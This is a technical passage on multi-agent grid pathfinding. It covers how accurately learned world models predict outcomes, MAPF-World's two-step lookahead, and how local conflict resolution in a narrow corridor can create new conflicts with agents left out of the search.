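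The experiments also show how quickly an inaccurate model can limit a search. On recorded sequences of actions, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.81 over eight steps and 0.65 over sixteen. Those sequences mostly started from different situations, which makes them easier to tell apart. In a harder test, Zou and colleagues restored the simulator to the same state and ran all eight candidates from there. The correlation averaged only 0.32 over five settings. The model picked the best candidate 27.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. It was therefore useful, but far from a substitute for an accurate simulator.

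MAPF-World applies short predictions to pathfinding itself. Its fast version chooses an action from the current observation alone. The full version feeds predictions back into its choice for two steps, then takes one step assuming every agent heads for its goal. The full version takes about 1.8 times as much computation per step as the fast one. It did better in nearly all tests, especially on complicated maps, and often finished an episode sooner because the agents needed fewer steps. But it is also a larger network with different training data, so the improvement may not come entirely from looking ahead.

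Predicting three steps worked less well than predicting two, probably because errors accumulated. But two steps are too few for many conflicts. In the corridor, A has to look five steps ahead from the start to see B arrive after A has stepped aside. Yang and colleagues also suspect that yielding in narrow passages may take more steps than the network can predict.

Grid pathfinding doesn't require a learned model of movement, because the simulator's rules are exact. The uncertainty comes from agents outside the search, whose policies may differ from those in the simulation, and from goals they have not yet received. A longer search can't remove this uncertainty.

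### New conflicts after a local solution

The last assumption fails when a search leaves out agents that its solution will affect. Suppose A is in cell 2 of the corridor, B is in cell 4, and a third robot, C, is behind A in cell 1 and going the same way. A search that simulates only A and B finds the same return whichever one steps aside. But if A enters the side cell, B moves into cell 3 and meets C head-on. If B steps aside instead, both A and C can pass. Simulating C as well, even if C only follows its usual policy, would reveal the difference.

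In larger crowds, a sensible local choice can also cause harm farther away. Follower slightly outperformed MATS-LP on the city maps with 256 agents, though the difference is too small to be conclusive. Skrynnik and colleagues suggest that Follower did better because it penalizes some routes, which spreads the agents across the map and leaves fewer conflicts to resolve. A search that covers only the next few moves of a few agents can't redirect traffic around a congested area, however well it resolves each encounter.

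Some planners check a local change against everyone's plans before accepting it. LNS2, for example, counts the colliding pairs in the whole team, which requires a central computer. For planners without one, the best evidence that local solutions help the whole team comes from PC²P. Its joint plans for stuck groups raised the success rate in every setting tested, so they must have prevented more failures than they caused.
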